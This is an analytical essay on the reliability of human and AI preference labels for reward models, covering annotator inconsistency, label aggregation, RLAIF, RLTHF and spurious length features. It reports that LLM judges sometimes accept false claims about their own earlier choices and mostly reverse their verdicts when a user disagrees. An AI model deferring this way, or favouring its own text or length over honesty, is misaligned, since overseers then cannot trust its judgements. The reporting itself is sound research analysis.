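Unlike non-attitudes, constructed preferences contain some information, because they show which considerations can sway a person. Repeating the question can expose both, but it won't expose an annotator who consistently reads the criterion in an unexpected way. For example, someone who takes "honest" to mean "free of false sentences" could see nothing wrong with A every time the developer asks.

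Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

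These percentages cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are meaningless. They also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange. The researchers matched exchanges by prompt, response and model but not by the earlier conversation, so differences in that conversation could explain some of the changes. It's also unclear how common such changes are. When the same person rated near-identical exchanges, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases in the main results, but in 55% of cases in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

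The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating also differed by 15 points between these two prompts, so averaging over many people didn't remove the effect of the wording.

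To see whether inconsistency affects majority judgements, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random from all themes. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall.

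Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the high-ratio annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. A high ratio may be a sign of careful reading, since someone who gives 10 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for instructions has a high ratio, while someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 90 has a ratio of zero. The detailed results also cover only simulations with panels of five, in which 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the low-ratio half and 11 when they came only from the high-ratio half, and they don't show where 18.6% comes from.

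The result shows that majority labels can depend heavily on which annotators are in the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Both datasets also use ratings, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses, as Christiano and colleagues found.

### Secretly swapped choices

Wu tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer in a pairwise comparison. The method comes from earlier experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

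Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. Four of the ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 participants reported none.

In one case, a participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer calling Lucifer himself a planet. The participant praised this answer for "specific and accurate information".

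The sample was small and came from a single crowdwork site. Each participant completed four of the 200 trials, so the trials provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would. The page showed only one response, without its original A or B label, so participants had to rely on memory. A professional annotator who can still see both responses might catch more swaps.

The main limit is that the swap came after participants had compared both responses and picked one, and an ordinary pipeline would have stored that pick. People can choose for good reasons and forget the choice a few seconds later. In 69 of the 200 justifications, participants cited content from the response they had really chosen, which suggests that many of them had reasons. The experiment shows that people can easily lose track of their choices, but it doesn't show that 91% of labels are arbitrary. Measuring that kind of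 instability would require showing people the same pair twice, which Wu leaves to future work.

### Why disagreement is often not noise

Annotators can also disagree because they have clear but different preferences. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators chose opposite responses, excluding those where everyone's preference was slight. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then examined samples of these pairs to find why annotators disagreed. Disagreement on a single pair can have more than one cause.

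| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

In one ambiguous request, the user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other showed the text a real server would display. Both are reasonable, so annotators who disagreed about which was better had not made a mistake. Identifying the causes of disagreements takes some judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately on them (kappa was just under 0.6). Still, errors account for far fewer disagreements than differences in style do.

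This affects an honesty score differently from a score for overall quality. Two people who disagree about length can both be right about which response they like better, but an annotator who is supposed to judge honesty and chooses by length is answering the wrong question. Neither dataset can show how often this happens, because the annotators weren't asked about honesty.

Standard reward models don't seem to distinguish pairs of responses that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged ratings from HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label, instead of the majority's choice, didn't help. These models did slightly worse than chance at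 telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a distribution of scores did better, though still not well.

### Averaging over hidden differences

A reward model's inputs normally include the prompt and the response but not who supplied the label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the annotator's income, their mood or the question they were answering.

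Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If mentioning the grant makes a response one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%, the average user gains 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model learns to penalise mentioning it because the labels record which response each person prefers, not how much they would gain from it.

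Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives on average. Suppose 100 annotators judge how helpful responses A, B and C are to the author, where C names the flaw harshly. Sixty want encouragement and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 want the truth and rank them B, C, A.

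| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, and the fitted scores predict that 58% of annotators will prefer B to A, though only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. So the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the annotators saw.

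B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers didn't choose this way of compromising and may not know they are using it. The method also rewards strategic answers. If the 60 who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. Paid annotators have little reason to coordinate like this, but users rating a product they rely on might.

Some hidden differences are harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank responses by their average value to annotators if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The result excludes some unusual distributions. Deviations don't follow the same distribution when one response divides people much more than another, as in the Pell Grant example. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average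 value from comparisons alone.

To test this on real data, they used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and hid whether each annotator had been asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time, one trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time.

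They also trained a reward model on both sets of labels to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution reduced the rate to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Predicting a distribution can therefore help even when nobody recorded which question each annotator answered, though a developer who knows this could simply train separate models.

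### Making labels more trustworthy

Developers can repeat some items to find out which annotators contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If 10,000 annotations cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 total. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since someone who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. Repeats also can't show whether an inconsistent annotator has no opinion or has one that depends on the context.

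Another approach is to give more weight to reliable annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each annotator gives the right label. Since nobody knows the right labels, their method first estimates them from everyone's answers, then uses those estimates to judge each person's reliability, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose one person who is right 90% of the time chooses B, and two who are right 60% of the time choose A. If their errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the probability that B is right is 80%.

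Huang and colleagues also gave pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agreed on them. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, this raised the win rate of a small Llama model trained on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered that of a Qwen model trained the same way from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and left them out of training.

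This method assumes that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe that preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but an annotator with unusual tastes can still get a low reliability score. The low score is reasonable if annotators are supposed to apply the developer's standard or report a fact, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it discounts the people who make the sample representative.

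Developers can also ask annotators to justify their choices in writing. In the manuscript example, a justification that described the flaw would show that an annotator who chose B had noticed it. But in Wu's study, 21% of the justifications given after the swaps defended content from the response the person had rejected, and 36% were too vague to trace to either response. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but did not test whether this produces better labels.

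Many comparisons are easy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. In PluriHarms, 89% of people gave ratings within 15 points of each other for an equivalent pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, compared with 58% for the reactor pair.

Keeping only the easy pairs therefore makes labels more consistent and can slightly improve training. When Huang and colleagues removed the MultiPref pairs that annotators felt least confident about, the Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%. But a reward model also has to score difficult cases. Annotators would readily agree that a reply inventing a publisher's offer is dishonest, but that label would do little to help the model score response A, which misleads the author without any false sentences.

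## What an AI label records, and how it compares with a human one

Developers can also ask a language model which of two responses is more honest and use its answers as preference labels. The model is faster and much cheaper than people. For AI labels, the argument's second premise holds only if the model applies the word "honest" as people would. Researchers usually test this by comparing its labels with human ones, although human labels are unstable too.

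### From written principles to labels

AI labelling for chat assistants began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution, and had a language model criticise and revise its own responses using them. A language model then compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, but they shaped the harmlessness labels by writing the principles instead of judging each pair.

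*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle from the constitution each time it compares two responses. If the principle is about honesty, response B should win, and if it is about warmth, response A might. A value that appears in six principles therefore influences about three times as many labels as one that appears in two, whether or not anyone intended that weighting.

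Training on labels of this kind is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a labelling procedure that they used at Google. Applied to the manuscript, it would work as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model what to look for, then gives the author's question and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2.
2. The model writes out its reasoning about which response is better.
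3. The researchers add this reasoning to the prompt, end it with "Preferred Response=", and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1.
4. They repeat the process with the responses in the opposite order and average the results.

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.9 when B comes first. The label is then 0.8 for B, and the best-fitting score gap is about 1.4.

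An AI's soft label of 0.8 for B comes from one model's token probabilities after it has read its own argument, whereas a 0.8 share of votes from 100 annotators means that 20 people disagreed. If the model concludes its argument by saying B is better, the probability of B could easily be 0.99, even for a pair that would divide people, and the best-fitting score gap would be 4.6. When a developer adds up scores for several values, a value with a very confident labeller would therefore count for more than its weight suggests.

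Lee and colleagues tried many prompts and measured how often the AI labels matched existing human ones. The wording made little difference. On summaries of Reddit posts, Google's PaLM 2 Large matched 76.1% of human labels when the prompt only asked which summary was better, and 78.0% when it listed detailed criteria and asked for reasoning. But adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt, without asking for reasoning, reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

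The written reasoning can be wrong. In one case, the model criticised a summary for saying that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Model size affected agreement with human labels much more than the prompt did. Agreement fell from 78.0% for the large model to 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices, including labelling each pair in both orders, compared with 67 cents for a human label. For the 92,000 pairs in the summarisation dataset, that comes to about $5,500 for AI labels and $62,000 for human ones. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the AI labelling.

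### The first direct comparison with human labels

Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI had not tested AI labels directly against human ones. Lee and colleagues did so for summarising posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. They trained one reward model on the human labels in public datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a policy. PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels, while the reward models and policies were all copies of the smallest PaLM 2 model. People judged the results without using either reward model.

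| Human evaluation | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the output of the policy trained on AI labels to that of the policy trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy. Correcting for length reduced their win rates against the starting policy to similar levels, 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

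On harmlessness, the starting policy scored 64%, and the policy trained on AI labels did clearly better than the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, whereas a single model may have applied the word more consistently.

To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers used a language model to judge how often each version's responses beat the starting policy's, and also read about a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore helped select even the policy trained on human labels, which could have made the two policies more alike.

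### Equal policies from different labels

The result is about how good the policies were, not how often the AI labeller agreed with the human annotators. Even with the best prompts, the AI labels contradicted the human ones on 22% of summaries, 28% of harmlessness pairs and 31% of helpfulness pairs.

A much worse labeller produced nearly the same improvement. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, it matched only 63% of human choices, yet people preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 68% of the time. With the large labeller, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement may have come from qualities that even a weak labeller can detect, such as whether a summary includes the main point of the post. If so, we can learn little from similar win rates about the cases on which labellers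 differ, and response A is likely to be one of them.

Some disagreement is normal, since people also disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% agreement on summaries with an estimate that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. But they measured the AI labels only on pairs where the human annotators were highly confident. If the human estimate includes less obvious pairs, the comparison overstates how well the AI does relative to people.

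The reward models themselves did differ in how well they predicted held-out human labels. For helpfulness, the model trained on human labels had a pairwise accuracy of 76.0%, and the one trained on AI labels had 67.8%. The gap was about five points for summaries and two for harmlessness. This comparison favours the model trained on human labels, because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. Still, someone who wants the score to measure a value as people understand it has reason to care about the eight-point gap in helpfulness, even if it made no difference to the policy.

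Policies with equal win rates can have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's writer, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when annotators rated 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote each one, the differences were not significant. The pattern may have been chance, or the sample may have been too small to confirm it.

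The experiment also didn't measure honesty separately from helpfulness. For helpful replies, the prompt asked for "the most helpful and honest response", and the human labels also combined the two qualities. A model could choose response B because it offers useful advice about revising the book or because A is misleading, and the label would be the same.

### Position, length and familiar text

AI labellers make some mistakes unrelated to the content of the responses, such as favouring whichever response appears in a particular position. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to the labeller in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice. The large model did so for 18% of pairs, almost always choosing the first summary, and the smallest did so for 56%, almost always choosing the second.

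Averaging over both orders removes much of this bias and can still leave a usable label. Suppose a model always favours the response it sees first, but gives A a probability of 0.6 when A is first and B a probability of 0.9 when B is first. The average label is 0.65 for B. This may be why the smallest model was still useful despite choosing by position more than half the time. A developer who asks only once and records only the winner loses the difference between those two probabilities.

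Language models also tend to favour long answers and text that they wrote themselves. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) treat both as known problems in *RLTHF*. They had used OpenAI's GPT models to label training data, so they chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the resulting policies, and they told it to favour concise answers. Using a judge from another company doesn't remove preferences that all the models share. A preference for familiar text matters most when the two responses come from different models, because neither response has an obvious advantage if one policy wrote both.

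Shared preferences also limit how much developers gain from collecting several AI labels. A majority vote corrects only independent mistakes, so three judges that misjudge the same pairs are no more accurate than one. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning from one model for each ordering of a pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suggest that the randomly sampled reasoning was worse.

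Combining different models is more promising. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI report strong biases in individual labellers, especially on questions with several acceptable answers or none. They therefore combined verdicts from a group of models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Combining verdicts corrects a bias only to the extent that the other models don't share it.

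An error in an automated process can also affect a whole dataset. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI ratings, had a scoring bug. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### How models apply vague principles

A written principle rarely settles every case, so the labeller has to use discretion. Buyl and colleagues studied this discretion with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that gathered principles from the public. The principles include being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair of responses in two safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, they asked GPT-4o which response better followed each principle, or whether neither did.

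The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favoured either response, or at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. The researchers call the latter consensus, and they used those pairs to measure how often a labeller went against every principle that applied.

They used the conflicts to work out each labeller's priorities. If rejecting cruelty favours one response and being helpful favours the other, the labeller's choice counts as a win for the principle that favours the chosen response. They fitted a weight for each principle from these wins, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses, and ranked the principles by weight. They compared this ranking with the one fitted to the dataset's human labels by calculating the percentage of pairs of principles that came in the opposite order. This percentage is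 0% for identical rankings and would average 50% for unrelated ones.

| Labeller | Goes against consensus: Anthropic data | Goes against consensus: Peking data | Priorities reversed: Anthropic data | Priorities reversed: Peking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on their labels | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35% | 25% |
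| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 53% | 16% |

The reward model in the table started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The three large language models scored much higher than people on following the principles, but GPT-4o had also decided what each principle required, so its own score mostly measures its agreement with itself, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. The other models may have benefited too, if they interpret the principles much as GPT-4o does. Unlike Anthropic's annotators, they could also decline to choose, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which they chose.

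Human and AI labels also differed in which principles they prioritised. In Anthropic's data, the principles with the most weight in the human labels were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. The three models' rankings were similar even though the models came from different companies, so a developer who adds a second AI labeller may not get an independent ranking of the principles.

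People and models may disagree partly because they were asked different questions. Anthropic's annotators chose the more harmful response, while the models chose the better one. The Peking dataset gives an idea of how much this matters, because its annotators labelled each pair for helpfulness and safety as well as overall. Compared with their overall labels, their helpfulness labels reversed 26% of the priorities, their safety labels reversed 32%, and GPT-4o's overall choices reversed 25%. On that dataset, replacing people with GPT-4o changed the priorities about as much as asking the same people a different question.

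A model has the same kind of discretion when it applies a single value. Like a human annotator, it may check only for false sentences and find nothing dishonest in A. Clearer guidelines can correct that reading, but the model still has to judge which omissions are serious. It also can't detect that A omits anything unless the prompt contains the manuscript or describes the flaw.

### Judges told that they chose the other response

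Wu found in an experiment that people rarely notice when somebody changes their answer, and ran a similar test on 15 language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu credited the model with the opposite choice and asked what made that response stronger. If the model had chosen B, for instance, Wu congratulated it on preferring A.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. This is much better than the human result, but the models had an easier task because their original answer and both responses were still in the conversation.

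To see whether the models were looking up their earlier reasoning, Wu repeated the test with first answers that contained only the choice. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still rejected nearly every false claim. The rise from near zero to over 50% reported in the paper's abstract describes an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

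Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu could test properly, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. A rate this high suggests that the models were mostly deferring to the user, though some reversals might have been reasonable if the first choice was a close call.

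Wu also reports that models accepted false claims more readily when their first preference was weak. However, the experiment counted a preference as weak if it contradicted the dataset's human label. This doesn't measure how uncertain the model was, because a model can confidently disagree with an annotator.

These results don't show that the original labels were wrong. In ordinary AI labelling, nobody replies to the model after it chooses, so it isn't pressed to change its answer. But it may defer when a prompt reveals which answer the developer expects or asks it to review an existing label. A judge told "our annotator preferred A" may agree for that reason alone, and its agreement would then be poor evidence that the annotator was right. Most of the models Wu tested are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

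### Combining AI and human labels

Pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries, and people liked the resulting policy no better than one trained on human labels alone. Later work divides the labelling between people and AI more deliberately.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI started with 40 million existing preference pairs, most of them containing text by language models, and used people to guide the AI labelling. Annotators carefully labelled a small set of "gold" pairs. For each new pair, the researchers retrieved similar gold pairs and put them in the AI labellers' prompt as examples. They repeatedly trained a reward model, found the kinds of pair it got wrong and collected more labels for them. In a second stage, reward models and AI labellers filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human help.

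The researchers compared four labelling methods by relabelling the gold pairs with each and measuring how well the new labels agreed with the originals. They counted a pair as objective if its label was uncontroversial and as subjective if people might reasonably dispute the label.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
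| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI labels were six points behind unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points behind on subjective ones. The combined methods did best, but the gold labels are not a neutral standard. The gold annotators could consult search engines and language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. They also checked and edited criteria that language models had drafted for each pair. People without AI tools were therefore trying to match people who had them. In the last row, the examples also came from the same gold set as the labels being matched. The table shows how well each method reproduces Skywork's process, which could differ from how well it identifies the better response.

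The researchers also tested how the labels affected a reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering new data with AI labels alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. They conclude that human curation is crucial and say they "did not observe satisfactory results from fully automatic curation alone".

A further experiment complicates this conclusion, because the benefit seems to have come mainly from people who checked facts and applied explicit criteria with the help of AI. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding the AI-drafted criteria increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. The three versions used different sets of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets already differed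 by up to 0.6 points, so unaided human labels may not have raised the score. Liu and colleagues also found language models more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming, in which few of the annotators were experts.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. The final training set had 26 million pairs, about 260 for every human label. This uses human effort efficiently, but if those few people read a criterion in an unusual way, the AI labellers could copy their reading across millions of pairs. The researchers couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on all the data, so their results don't rule out better automatic labelling by newer models.

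### Choosing which pairs people should label

Xu and colleagues at Microsoft try to send people only the pairs that an AI labeller is likely to get wrong. Their method, RLTHF, starts with a language model labelling everything. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and sort the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each one:

- If the reward model strongly agrees with the label, they keep it.
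- If it strongly favours the other response, they reverse the label.
- People label pairs from the range just above the ones to be reversed, where the reward model finds little support for the AI's choice.

The researchers train the next reward model on the labels they kept and on the human labels, counting each human label four times. They then repeat the process, using a quarter of the dataset to save effort.

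On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels had a pairwise accuracy of 74.7%. Adding human labels for 6% of the pairs raised this to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, adding human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Without any human labels, the repeated training hardly improved accuracy.

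The human labels in this experiment were partly artificial, however. Xu and colleagues took them from existing datasets, trained a reward model on them, and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those for the summaries. They regarded these labels as mistakes, but some probably recorded a minority's real preferences. The resulting labels were ones a reward model could predict, which made them easier for another reward model to match. Accuracy would probably have been lower against the annotators' original choices.

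A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that reversing the labels helped training. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each policy's responses beat those of a model trained only to imitate good responses.

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate: Anthropic data | Win rate: Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
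| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Policies trained on GPT-4o's labels were about as good as those trained on the original human labels, much as Lee and colleagues had found. RLTHF did better than both, perhaps because it discards uncertain pairs. But an AI judge picked the winners, so the table can't show whether people would agree.

RLTHF can also miss mistakes that the labeller makes consistently, because it looks for labels that seem out of place among the others, and the reward model learns a consistent mistake. If GPT-4o always preferred replies that leave out bad news, the reward model would learn to score those replies highly. Its scores would then agree strongly with the labels, so the method would keep those labels and send other pairs to people. Xu and colleagues do have people check a small sample (less than 0.1% of the data) of the labels that the reward model is most confident about,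 which might reveal a serious problem of this kind.

Developers can reduce this risk by having people label some random pairs too. If the AI is wrong about a quarter of the time, 400 random pairs are enough to estimate its error rate to within about four percentage points. For an honesty score, the developers could draw a separate sample of pairs in which one response omits bad news. If people choose the omission in 15% of those pairs and the AI chooses it in 40%, the developers could correct this difference by rewriting the prompt or having people label all such pairs.

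### Using the judge's verdict as the reward

A developer who trusts an AI judge can skip the reward model and let the judge score responses while the policy trains. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version of this by prompting the smallest PaLM 2 model to rate each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If the judge gives a response a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the score is 7.1. They then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

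For summaries, people preferred the policy trained by direct judging to the starting policy 74% of the time. The figure was 68% for a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small model's comparisons. When people compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the summaries from direct judging 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Direct judging also worked for helpful replies, where people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

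Lee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement. A reward model copies its labeller imperfectly, and it becomes out of date as the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the training data. A judge avoids the copying step and needs no retraining. A third possibility is that the small model was better at rating one response than at comparing two, since position bias can't affect a single rating. The experiment switched from comparisons to ratings and removed the reward model at the same time, so it can't separate these explanations.

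Judges can also reason before they answer, which helps when a response can be checked. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions with right and wrong answers, Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini chose the correct response 86% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 80% for their main 8-billion-parameter reward model. o3-mini scored higher on programming (100% against 79%) but lower on factual knowledge (68% against 77%).

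A judge is useful for measuring a value mainly because developers can read its instructions and change them. For example, they can revise the prompt's definition of honesty without collecting new labels. A rubric makes the definition even more specific by listing explicit criteria, which leave the judge less discretion than the word "honest" does.

Each manuscript needs its own criteria, which language models can draft. When people at Skywork checked 500 sets of AI-drafted criteria, they gave the lists of desirable qualities an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the guidelines for choosing between the responses 4.0. But if one model writes the criteria and another applies them, human judgement may enter only through such spot checks. That can cause problems, as in the privacy experiments described earlier, where the same judge improved policies when it had human annotations but made them worse when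 it didn't.

Direct judging also takes more computation than labelling pairs to train a reward model. Training a policy on the Reddit posts with Lee and colleagues' settings requires scoring up to about 930,000 responses, while labelling the dataset's 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 judgements. A small reward model trained on those labels can then score the responses. A developer can therefore use a larger and more accurate model for labelling than would be practical for judging every response during training.

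The judge may also change. Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because Google can alter the PaLM 2 models it offers through its cloud service. If a developer relies on a hosted judge, the same two responses about the manuscript could get different honesty scores a few months later, even with the same prompt. Relabelling a fixed set of pairs from time to time would reveal the change.

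## What reward models learn besides the value

The argument's third premise is that the trained network ranks new responses by honesty as well as it ranks the labelled ones. This premise can fail because anything that correlates with honesty in the labelled pairs, such as length or a cautious tone, can also raise the score. The network also starts as a language model, so some of its biases come from its earlier training on ordinary text.

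### Four pairs that fit two explanations

Suppose a developer has four labelled pairs. Annotators chose the more honest response every time, and in three pairs it was also the longer one, because explaining a problem usually takes more words than hiding it. A "length score" is based only on length and gives each response one point for every 20 words.

| Question | Words in the honest response | Words in the other response | Gap in length score | Loss |
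|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is my manuscript ready for publishers? | 180 | 90 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Is this rash serious? | 150 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Will my café make money? | 210 | 120 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Should I audition for the choir? | 60 | 70 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The length score has an average loss of 0.27. A true honesty score that put the honest response 1.2 points ahead in every pair would have an average loss of 0.26. Widening those gaps would lower the honesty score's loss, but a large network could match it by using length for three pairs and memorising the choir pair as an exception. The two scores would then disagree badly on new responses. If response A praised the manuscript for 300 words and response B named the flaw in 80, the length score would put A ahead by 11 points.

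More labels help a reward model separate honesty from length if they include enough pairs in which the honest response is the shorter one, but they may not completely stop it from rewarding length. A network that detects honesty imperfectly can predict labels better by giving length some weight, because length helps predict the honesty it misses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so it can be impossible to tell a spurious feature from a relevant one.

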